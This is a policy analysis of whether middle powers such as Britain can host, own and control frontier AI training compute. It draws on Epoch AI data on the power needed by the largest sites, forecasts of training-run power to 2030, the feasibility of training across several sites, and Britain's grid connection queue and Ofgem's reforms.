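# Can middle powers build sovereign frontier compute under grid constraints?

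## Background: training, sovereignty and power supply

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that draw very large amounts of electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, or "compute", at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other governments are now deciding whether to attract data centres, pay for their own, or keep renting capacity abroad. Electricity supply limits their options because the power lines and power stations that a large data centre needs can take far longer to build than the data centre itself. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates a construction time of around two years for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

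Middle powers want sovereign compute mostly because they fear dependence. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (quoted in the Asian Century Institute's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney at Davos 2026*). The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which ministers commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford, called investment in AI an asymmetric bet, because if the technology keeps advancing, a country without a stake in it may find that others decide the future of its science and work. But building at home may not remove the dependence. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and concluded that a local building does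 not guarantee control when a foreign company runs it.

### Middle powers and the frontier

A middle power is a state with real economic and diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China, such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses a narrower definition for AI: countries that cannot compete with the US and China in the AI race but still aim to influence the technology. Using that definition would settle part of this report's question in advance. Britain plainly cannot match the whole American building programme, but hosting a single site of the largest kind is a much smaller undertaking.

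Frontier training means training a model at or near the largest scale anyone is attempting at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. The power needed grows more slowly, doubling each year according to Chatham House, because chips improve and training runs can last longer. At that rate, a site with enough power for frontier training when it is announced would have an eighth of the power needed three years later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier.

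Developers use chips for training, for research and for inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and development, which includes training. A country can therefore host a good deal of useful compute without hosting frontier training. Developers could also divide a training run between several smaller sites, which would suit countries with spare power in many small pockets. But Epoch's best guess was that they would mostly keep training in one place for another two years, since single sites were growing fast enough and links between sites add points of failure.

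### Hosting, owning and keeping control

The word "sovereign" is harder to define. Nvidia, the dominant AI chipmaker, applies "sovereign AI" to computing investments that non-US governments support. According to Epoch AI, these investments made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, yet companies appear to own most of the projects. The British action plan uses "sovereign" only for compute that the public sector owns or allocates, which it projects will be the smallest part of national supply. It calls privately owned capacity in Britain "domestic". The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with different requirements for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*

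Under the action plan, a publicly owned British supercomputer would count as sovereign even if an American decision could stop it. A stricter definition is more useful here, in which sovereign compute is AI computing capacity that a state can direct and keep running without another state's permission. Hosted compute is the AI chips on a country's territory, whoever owns them.

Public debate tends to merge three questions: whether a country can host a frontier site, whether its government or companies can own one, and whether it can keep one running against the wishes of a foreign government.

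Hosting compute mainly requires land, planning permission and power. Owning it also requires money, and ownership is hard to pin down because one firm may own the building, another the chips, and a third may use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud providers. A site in Britain could belong to one American company and train models for another, while Britain supplied the land and electricity.

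Control over a data centre depends partly on law. Richardson and colleagues distinguish two grounds on which a state can claim authority over one. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle allows it to regulate its own companies wherever they work. Both the United States and Britain therefore have a legal claim on an American-run data centre in Britain. Which claim prevails depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

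The chips give a foreign government another means of pressure. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) measures a country's position at three levels: the compute on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. A country can do well on the first two and still depend entirely on American chips. Export controls stop new shipments, so an existing site would go on working while its hardware aged. An order to the company that runs the site could cut off machines already installed, which is why Richardson and colleagues see operators as a complement to export controls.

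Chatham House judges full self-sufficiency in AI impossible even for the United States and China. Brookings (2026) finds choke points at every layer from minerals to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence" through alliances, multiple suppliers, and standards that make it easier to switch between them. Sovereignty over compute is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on which governments could stop a site, by what means, and how soon it would take effect.

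### Power, energy and the size of a site

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large power station. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh).

A kettle and a fridge show why the difference between power and energy matters. The kettle draws about three kilowatts for a few minutes a day. The fridge averages perhaps a hundredth of that but runs all the time, so it can easily use more energy over a year. The kitchen wiring still has to carry the kettle's load. Likewise, a national grid needs enough lines and power stations to meet its highest demand, however brief.

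Average power is yearly energy divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. Epoch AI does this calculation for Seattle, which uses about 9 million MWh a year, or 1 GW on average. The city's demand varies with the time of day and the season. A data centre's owner wants to keep expensive chips busy around the clock, so a 1 GW site draws nearly 1 GW even on a winter evening, when other demand is also high. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that training clusters can also cause rapid power swings that strain the grid connection.

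A site's percentage share of national power also depends on whether it is compared with average output over a year or with the peak. Epoch AI estimated that a 3.3 GW site, the largest then planned, would take about 9% of the electricity that Britain generated in 2024. The same site comes to about 7% of Great Britain's peak, which is 45 GW according to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026).

IT power and facility power are also often confused. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines IT power as the peak draw of the computing equipment itself. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Cooling is a large engineering job because AI chips sit so close together. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors, draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, and needs liquid cooling. If a site uses 1.25 watts in total for each watt of computing, a 1 GW connection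 can run 800 MW of computers. Companies do not always state which measure they mean. For example, Epoch had to judge that OpenAI's published gigawatt figures most likely refer to IT power.

### How a data centre gets its electricity

In Great Britain, transmission owners own the high-voltage lines and distribution network operators own the lower-voltage ones. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand, and developers contract with it for transmission connections. Ofgem regulates the grid. In September 2026 the government announced Great British Grid, a publicly owned body intended to speed up network building (Mishra, 2026, *UK launches Great British Grid to speed-up connections*).

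A developer first needs a site that it owns or has the landowner's authority to use. It then applies to NESO, giving the capacity in megawatts, the type of project, the point of connection and an outline timetable, as NESO's *Your Connections journey* describes. NESO checks whether the project is ready to proceed. Projects that pass get "Gate 2" status and a full offer. The rest get "Gate 1" status and an indicative offer that only holds a place, and their developers can reapply later.

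Once the technical data are in order and the developer has paid the fee, the transmission owner has three months to prepare the offer. In England and Wales the transmission owner is National Grid, whose *What to expect end to end on your connections journey* describes the studies its engineers run on a computer model of the network with the new load attached. Thermal studies check whether lines and equipment can carry the extra current within their ratings. Voltage studies check for instability and identify any additional equipment needed to correct it. Fault studies calculate the worst-case fault current, which determines the size of the circuit breakers.

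National Grid uses the results to design and price a connection, and NESO issues the offer. A developer who signs it must put up financial security but is not obliged to build. Ofgem describes a place in the queue as an option that has so far been cheap to hold.

National Grid may then extend an existing substation that has room. Otherwise it has to find land for a new one, obtain planning consent, consult the local community and build it. A large load can also overload lines elsewhere on the network, which then need upgrading before the site can draw its full power. Ofgem expects data centres to trigger more of these upgrades, known as network reinforcement, as individual projects grow. Some of the work requires taking parts of the live network out of service, which engineers have to plan with NESO.

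Compliance checks begin about a year before the site is due to go live. When the site passes, NESO issues a notice that permits energisation, the first flow of power. Time to power is the time from the decision to build until enough electricity is available to run the chips. Ofgem uses the phrase "speed to power" and regards it as a significant constraint on AI infrastructure worldwide.

### Short of power stations or short of wires

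A country can have enough generating capacity and still be unable to connect a site. Suppose wind farms in northern Scotland produce more than the region can use while the lines south are full. The system operator has to turn some of them down and run gas plants nearer the cities. Meanwhile, a data centre near London may still have to wait for a connection because the local substation has no room. Another Scottish wind farm would not help that data centre, but a new line, a bigger substation or moving the project to Scotland would.

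Britain has many proposed power stations. NESO's *About Connections Reform* put the connection queue at more than 738 GW, against the 200–225 GW of clean generating capacity that the government's 2030 target requires. Many of those projects will never be built, but the viable ones need the same lines and substations that data centres are waiting for. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* attributes the long build times to decades of underinvestment in the networks.

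A site can also have a strong grid connection when the country is short of power. When a coal power station closes, its substation and heavy lines may remain, so a data centre on the site could connect with little new construction. But the closure also removes firm power, meaning electricity available at all hours whatever the weather. On a still January evening the whole system may have little to spare, and a new load adds to the shortage wherever it connects. More firm generation, storage or a cable to a neighbouring country with a surplus would help, but extra lines within the country would not.

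Whether power generation or delivery is the bigger constraint depends partly on how much a country wants to build. For one large site, the harder problem is probably delivering several gigawatts to a single place. Many such sites also strain generation. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need up to 30 GW by late 2027, which it reckons would equal about 90% of British generation.

Developers have two ways around the wait. They can accept a flexible connection, which the network company provides sooner on condition that the site cuts its draw when the network is short of capacity. Epoch describes arrangements that cut a data centre's load during 1% to 5% of the year, or roughly 90 to 440 hours. The British government is considering a compulsory version for very large users that would cover "network or system stress", the two shortages described above. Developers can also generate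 power on site, either until the grid connection is ready or permanently. Abilene started with on-site gas turbines and plans to scale up through the grid. On-site gas plants avoid the crowded lines and add firm power, but they need fuel, and importing it gives another foreign party some leverage over the site.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on middle powers and frontier compute is easiest to follow in roughly the order in which a project meets its obstacles. Trend data on the largest sites show how much power a host would have to find. Queue records list connection requests and the dates offered, but they measure interest better than future demand, because a place in the queue commits nobody to build. System plans set out which power stations and lines officials expect, and when. Project histories are a check on those expectations, though only a handful of large British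 sites have a history yet. Comparisons with other countries help to separate delays specific to Britain from those any grid would impose.

Investment models estimate the financial cost of delay, and forecasts use building rates to estimate each country's share of compute. Both are only as reliable as their assumptions about chips and demand. Ownership data help answer the second and third questions but have large gaps. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects they reviewed. None of these records can measure whether hosting compute would give a state more say over how the world governs AI, and the evidence on that question is mainly policy argument.

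## Trend data: the power a frontier site needs

In November 2026, the largest operating AI data centre that Epoch AI could find was Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI developer Anthropic uses. It had about 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. A middle power would have needed about a gigawatt for the computers alone to host a site as large as the biggest in late 2026, and anyone starting to build then would need to plan for more.

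### How Epoch AI measures a site

Companies rarely publish these figures, so Epoch AI estimates them. Its researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then study satellite images, permits and sometimes drone or thermal photographs. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for, because nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and the chillers and cooling towers that remove it are large enough to see from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that analysts measure this equipment to infer how much power the site can use. Where they know the type and number of chips, they multiply the count by the server power per chip. This method is more reliable, but the information is harder to get.

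Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The order may also depend on whether sites are ranked by IT power or by facility power, which is what a host country has to supply. To get facility power, Epoch by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 at hyperscalers' sites and by 1.4 elsewhere, which gives about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle and 1,320 MW for Colossus 2.

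Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, up from 13 American sites with about 15% when it launched in November 2025. Epoch includes a planned site only after construction has started and completion looks likely. It concentrates on sites that will reach 100 MW or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Most of the sites it misses are probably small, so its figure for the largest site is more reliable than a national total added up from the same data.

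### How fast the largest site grows

Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and the record rose from about 80,000 in August 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. These growth rates imply that each watt delivered about 43% more computing every year. Leading AI chips have become about 40% more efficient a year, which is similar, but the two figures are not independent because Epoch uses efficiency trends to estimate some sites' computing capacity.

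Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch tracks under construction, should have about 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is about 2.7 GW of facility power, or 6% of Great Britain's peak demand. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW by then, and sites in New Mexico and Louisiana more than 1,600 MW each. These plans fall short of the trend. If the record kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present size, it would reach about 3.5 GW in spring 2028. Projects not yet started could close some of the gap, since the quickest American builders expect to reach a gigawatt about a year after breaking ground. Completion dates also slip, even in the United States. In November 2025, Epoch expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027.

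### The forecast for 2030

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the American power industry, forecast how much power the largest single training run would need. They calculated the growth in power by dividing the growth in compute by the growth in chip efficiency and by the growth in the length of runs, since a longer run spreads the same work over more days (EPRI, *Scaling Intelligence*, 2025).

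Training compute grew about fourfold a year, while each year chips became 1.4 times as efficient and runs lasted 1.26 times as long. Dividing 4 by 1.4 and then by 1.26 gives power growth of about 2.27 times a year. Epoch and EPRI also measured power growth directly from the clusters that developers used, and found 2.2 times a year.

To 2030, they kept compute growth at 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, and assumed efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure averages the 26% trend for a broad set of chips and the 40% trend for the leading ones. The higher figure adds a one-off doubling over five years from training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. They expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because many already take around 100 days and developers want to release new models every few months. Run length also has a ceiling of 14 or 15 months,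 because a longer run would produce a weaker model than one that started later on better chips and finished on the same day.

The middle values of the ranges give power growth of about 2.6 times a year (4.2 divided by 1.42 and by 1.15). Epoch and EPRI drew many random combinations from the ranges, and most gave growth between 2.2 and 2.9 times a year. Over five years, 2.2-fold annual growth multiplies power by about 52, and 2.9-fold growth by about 205. Starting from 100 MW in early 2025, power would reach 5 to 21 GW. The published range is 4 to 16 GW, which matches a start slightly below 80 MW.

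The forecast's weakest step is probably its assumption about training duration. Epoch and EPRI forecast that power will grow faster than its historical 2.2 times a year, mainly because they expect training runs to lengthen more slowly and assume developers will respond by building bigger clusters. They acknowledge that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, which would keep power growth closer to the old trend. The efficiency assumption has a similar problem, because developers may use better chips to do more computing with the same power.

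Epoch and EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply this much electricity. They doubted that a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. The top of their range, 16 GW, is more than half of the AI data centre capacity that existed worldwide at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts at roughly 30 GW. Money is another limit, since at this pace a single training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Epoch AI had earlier projected 9 GW for 2030 by extending the growth of the largest AI supercomputers, also without considering where the power would come from.

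Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast against the training runs of 2026, because developers of closed models have released little about their runs since early 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The table instead checks the forecast indirectly, by comparing it with the largest site at each date. Site figures are converted to facility power using Epoch's default ratio. The November 2026 range for a run comes from applying the two growth rates to 100 MW.

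| Date | Largest training run, forecast | Largest site |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 0.4–0.7 GW | about 1.2–1.3 GW, operating |
| 2028 | 1–2 GW | about 2.7 GW, under construction |
| 2030 | 4–16 GW | none of this size on Epoch AI's list |

So far the largest sites have had enough power for the runs in the forecast. The sites have grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, near the bottom of the range. Company totals have risen faster. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, but that power served research and users as well as training. The 2026 evidence makes 4 or 5 GW a more plausible size than 16 GW for the largest run of 2030.

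### One run or a whole site

A site's capacity limits the size of a training run there, but the run may be much smaller. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor. Amazon's campus for Anthropic can reportedly support one very large run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if such runs prove unnecessary. Some companies may overbuild to keep the option of a very large run. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI power.

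A country that wants frontier AI within its borders therefore has to decide which part of this work it wants. If it hosted only the final training run for a foreign developer, the run would occupy the machines for perhaps a hundred days and produce a file. Even a model with 72 trillion parameters, far larger than any whose size is public, would take up about 144 terabytes, which could be sent abroad over an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection in about 32 hours. The site would remain useful for later work, but hosting the run would give the state no hold over the model.

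The final training run matters much more to a state that has a domestic developer or that wants to be able to train a model without another government's consent. Experiments and inference can be spread across many medium-sized sites, but a large training run is the hardest part of the work to divide.

Training now includes several kinds of job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, alongside fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and many machines can run the attempts separately. Epoch expects these easily divided jobs to take much of the compute in future clusters. If so, the share of a developer's work that needs one giant site will shrink, although the largest pretraining runs may still grow.

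### Training across several sites

Pretraining is the hard part for a country without a giant site. The simplest way to divide it among sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. From that share, the site computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust each of the model's parameters. The sites combine their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy, and start the next batch. The training data can stay where they are, but the sites have to exchange gradients after every batch, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters.

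Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a 10 GW training run, at the scale of the 2030 forecast, split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is beside an underused gas power station with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the sites.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete each update in 4.8 seconds. Epoch allows 5% of that time for communication, about a quarter of a second. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). A link carrying 6 petabits a second would move it in 0.19 seconds, and the signal's travel time around the ring adds only 0.024 seconds. The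 exchange therefore fits within Epoch's limit and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

Six petabits a second is thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. On land, Epoch estimates that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of chips. Distance is therefore a small obstacle if the owner can lay dedicated cable.

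By 2026, companies had begun to train single models across several data centres. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models in data centres in different metropolitan areas. The research firm SemiAnalysis described four linked Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart, but the single-site baseline for that run used only 3,072 chips, a small fraction of a frontier cluster.

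Microsoft has gone furthest in scale. It has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the wider network. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the availability of land and power as the reason for dividing the work. Microsoft says the network lets the sites train a single model together, but it names no finished model trained this way.

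Another approach is to send less data. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind split the chips into eight groups that each trained a copy of the model independently. At every step a group sent one twenty-fourth of its parameters to a central program, which merged whatever had arrived without waiting for stalled groups. The method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training. The method also worked with two generations of chips in the same run, which would suit a country whose sites opened in different years.

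This evidence comes from models much smaller than those at the frontier. Douillard and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and quality slipped slightly when they divided a small model among sixteen groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter run across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model with published training details when Epoch worked its example, had 2 trillion parameters. Nobody has published a run of that size with such sparse communication. Groups that train over the ordinary internet are further behind. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, Epoch AI found that their runs were growing about twentyfold a year but judged them unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

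Going by the forecast, a country with several 200 MW sites and no prospect of a 2 GW one would have needed two to four of them for the largest training run of late 2026, and would need five to ten in 2028 and at least twenty in 2030. Connecting ten sites on a 1,500 km ring would cost about $140 million in fibre and switches at Epoch's American prices, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. Signals would also take less time to travel around this ring than around the longer one in Epoch's example. This looks technically feasible, at least with dedicated fibre and one organisation in charge of all the sites.

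Splitting the load across sites eases a shortage of power lines but not of power stations, because ten 200 MW sites use as much electricity as one 2 GW site. Even a 200 MW connection is large, and Epoch cites American figures in which requests above that size take more than 55 months to process. The country would also need permits for every site and for the cables between them, and the sites would have to be ready at about the same time unless the country used a method that lets late ones join.

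Developers with a choice still prefer a single campus. Multiple sites add points of failure and make scheduling harder, and a future training method might need more communication than long-distance cables can carry. Epoch expects developers to spread across sites of several hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts only when they want more than about 10 GW in total. A middle power offering ten small sites to a foreign developer would therefore be competing with places that can offer one large one. A government building for its own purposes would have more freedom, since it could accept a slower and more complicated training run in order to keep it in the country.

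### The objection from efficiency

A middle power arguably does not need this much power. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with models trained on about a tenth of the compute used for comparable American ones. Its DeepSeek-V3 model needed only about 3 MW to train, and it matched or beat a Meta model trained with ten times the compute. Over the past decade, better algorithms have improved training efficiency about threefold a year, according to research that Epoch and EPRI cite. At that rate, a developer can match last year's result with about a third of the compute, and a result from three years ago with about a twenty-seventh. By this argument, a 200 MW site could train very capable models, only somewhat later than the leaders.

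Frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year through a decade of efficiency gains, according to Epoch and EPRI. Better algorithms make each unit of compute more valuable, so the leading companies adopt them and use more compute as well. After DeepSeek's R1 model won wide praise in January 2025, every American hyperscaler announced substantially higher AI investment for the year. A country with a tenth of the leaders' power and the same algorithms still has about a tenth of their effective compute. Reasoning models also need training and get better with more of it, although some people expected them to reduce the need for training because they do more of their computing when they answer a question.

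Each argument holds for a different goal. A country that wants good models for its hospitals, ministries and companies has a strong case for building smaller sites. Epoch notes that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best in quality. But a country with only smaller sites could not claim to host frontier training, because the leaders can copy its efficiency gains and train at a far larger scale.

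The objection would be stronger if the leaders stopped scaling. Epoch and EPRI found little sign of a plateau, but they think fourfold growth must end, almost certainly by the 2030s, because costs that double every year rise a thousandfold in a decade. An early slowdown would let a site of fixed size stay near the frontier for much longer and make a late start less of a disadvantage.

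## Queue records: the wait for a British grid connection

Great Britain's electricity demand peaked at 45 GW in 2025. By June of that year, projects that would draw power from the grid held contracts for 125 GW, up from 41 GW in November 2024. *Curate*, Ofgem's July 2026 consultation on this demand queue, attributes about 73 GW of the total to data centres. That much power would supply 27 sites the size of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in 2028.

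### What the queue contains

Almost all the growth came from projects applying to the high-voltage transmission network, where contracts rose from 17 GW to 97 GW, compared with a rise from 24 GW to 29 GW on the lower-voltage distribution networks. Apart from data centres, the queue is mostly hydrogen plants, industry and transport. Ofgem counts around 315 data centre projects and sorts them by size.

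| Size of data centre | Projects | Capacity requested | Share of data centre queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 MW | 0.1% |
| 10–50 MW | 47 | 1,370 MW | 1.9% |
| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3,492 MW | 4.8% |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36,632 MW | 50.2% |
| 500 MW or more | 40 | 31,408 MW | 43.0% |

The 40 largest projects in the queue average 785 MW, and the biggest is around 1,500 MW. A connection of that maximum size could supply the largest site operating in late 2026, which needs about 1.2 to 1.3 GW including cooling, but not Fairwater's planned 2.7 GW. To match the frontier of 2028, a British site would need a bigger connection than any single data centre in the queue has requested, or one developer would have to combine several neighbouring entries.

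Ofgem based this account on several sets of returns. NESO, the system operator, sent demand projects a voluntary information request in November 2025, then a mandatory one to everyone in the transmission queue on 13 March 2026. Distribution companies ran a voluntary survey of their own queues the same month, and NESO combined the results. The companies' trade association separately totalled the figures for data centres in those queues. Ofgem also checked the answers against Companies House records.

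Estimates of how much grid capacity data centres are seeking still differ. NESO's voluntary survey found about 140 data centres asking for roughly 50 GW at transmission level, according to the UK government. Ofgem's press release announcing its consultation put data centres at "at least 80" GW of the queue, but also gave the consultation's figure of 73 GW. The gap between Ofgem's two figures is larger than the 6 GW of AI data centre capacity that the government wants by 2030.

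### Why the queue swells

Applying for a connection has cost little more than the engineering studies and the paperwork. Land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than the same land without them. Ofgem identifies several kinds of business that try to profit from this difference. Powered land developers secure land, permission and a connection, then sell the package to someone who will build. Landowners sometimes do the same with their own land. Energy companies may also look for a hyperscaler or data centre operator as a partner.

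Such a firm might sensibly apply for connections at five sites, since any one could fail if the council refuses permission, the landowner withdraws or the grid date is too late. The firm may need to sell only one to make a good return, and the other four cost almost nothing to keep. When many firms do this, connections become scarcer, which raises the value of land that already has one and attracts more applicants. Far fewer companies want to buy or use the eventual computing capacity.

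An earlier reform, known as TMO4+, added to the pressure. It requires generation and storage projects to fit government targets for each technology and region, and it moved more than 300 GW of them down the queue. Demand projects had only to show that they were ready to proceed, for example by holding land rights, according to the law firm CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025). Battery developers therefore had a reason to become data centre developers. Ofgem found that at least 9 GW in the transmission queue had switched from battery to data centre between May 2024 and August 2025. The law firm Foot Anstey saw the same shift among its clients, and its *How the Demand Connections’ reform will impact data centre development* attributes it partly to the crowded battery queue.

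These switches account for about an eighth of the data centre queue. They are probably the clearest evidence of speculation in the queue, because the developers chose the site and the connection before deciding to build a data centre.

### Requests and real projects

Ofgem calls a project "speculative" if it has no credible end user, or if its developer shows no credible intention and ability to build it. A non-viable project is one unlikely to be switched on for other reasons, such as a lack of finance or planning permission. Ofgem believes the queue holds "a material volume" of both kinds but does not estimate how much.

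At Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per MW, building the whole queue would cost roughly £693 billion, or about 23% of Britain's yearly economic output. For comparison, the four largest technology companies planned to spend a total of about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. Ofgem's average probably leaves out most of the chips, which Epoch AI expects to cost more than the buildings, so the full cost would probably be higher.

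Only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity is under construction and more than two-fifths has no announced tenant, according to Science Works research reported by Koopman (2026) in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* the day after the October Budget. Some of the sites without announced tenants may have prospective ones, since developers often keep customer talks confidential. But Will Stone, who contributed to the research, concluded that demand for computing in Britain might be low, in addition to the known problems with planning and the grid. If so, part of the pipeline would stay unbuilt even with faster grid connections.

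The system operator's long-term scenarios also show far less capacity than the queue. A NESO source told Alexander (2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*) that data centres might have 4 to 6 GW of connected capacity by 2030 and 6 to 15 GW by 2050. About 2 GW is connected now, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026). The top of the 2050 range is about a fifth of what developers have requested.

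The queue can also miss real demand. It closed to new transmission applications at the end of June 2025 and was still closed in March 2026, while NESO and the network companies issued revised offers. A company that decided to build in Britain after the closure would not appear in the figures. The 73 GW reflects demand in mid-2025 for a cheap option on a connection, which is some evidence of the value of grid access but little guide to how many data centres Britain will get.

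An inflated queue still slows real projects. NESO and the network companies use the queue to decide where to build lines and substations. Engineers have to study requests for projects that may never be built, and they may plan expensive reinforcement in the wrong places. A developer with a customer and finance can wait behind a request for a field whose owner hopes to sell it.

### How long developers wait

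Ofgem's table sorts projects by size, not connection date, so there is only indirect evidence about the typical wait. Five distribution-connected data centres of more than 40 MW are at the short end, with connection dates in 2027 or 2028. They need no assessment of their effect on the transmission network.

Large sites that need new transmission equipment wait much longer. *Datacentre connections* (2026), by the consultancy Frontier Economics, uses the example of a 500 MW project whose connection is seven years away because it needs a new substation or deeper network upgrades. Ofgem tested its proposals on connection dates of 2029, 2032 and 2035. These are examples chosen to illustrate a policy, not averages, though Frontier Economics and Ofgem presumably considered them realistic.

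Official statements tend to give the years a reform would save. In November 2025 the UK government said its measures for AI Growth Zones, designated areas where AI data centres get help with grid access, planning and power prices, would cut time to power by up to five years. Ofgem says that about 7.8 GW of projects have moved forward by an average of six years since the wider connections reforms began, so those projects must have faced an average wait of more than six years. Most of them were probably generators and batteries, since Ofgem separately expects a similar effect on demand projects.

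A wait of around seven years is therefore plausible for a site of several hundred megawatts in a crowded part of the network, and two or three years for a smaller site where the local network has room. A seven-year wait is a serious problem for frontier training. American sites already under construction should have about twice the power of today's largest sites by 2028, and a British gigawatt site that joined the queue now and connected in 2033 would open five years later.

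### Curate: putting a price on a place

Ofgem, NESO and the government have divided their reforms into three parts, called Curate, Plan and Connect. Under Curate, developers would have to put money behind their requests and prove they are making progress.

Ofgem's main proposal is a commitment fee for data centres of 40 MW or more, which make up 99% of the requested capacity. A developer would guarantee the full amount on accepting a connection offer and get it back when the site is switched on. The fee would be 2.5% to 7.5% of the average construction cost, which Ofgem puts at £9.5 million per MW. That is £237,500 to £712,500 per MW, so a 100 MW site would have to guarantee £23.8 million to £71.3 million, and a 1 GW site up to £713 million. Developers could use cash, a bank's letter of credit or a performance bond.

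A developer that abandons the project would lose the whole sum, and one that reduces its request would lose the share for the capacity it gives up. Ofgem would use the forfeited money to lower consumers' transmission network charges. Developers could leave the queue without paying before the fee takes effect, and the number that do so would be the first real measurement of how much of the 73 GW is speculative.

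The rates are high by international standards. Spain asks for €40,000 per MW and Texas $50,000. Ofgem thinks the Spanish scheme has had little effect on the queue there and that the Texan one is too recent to judge.

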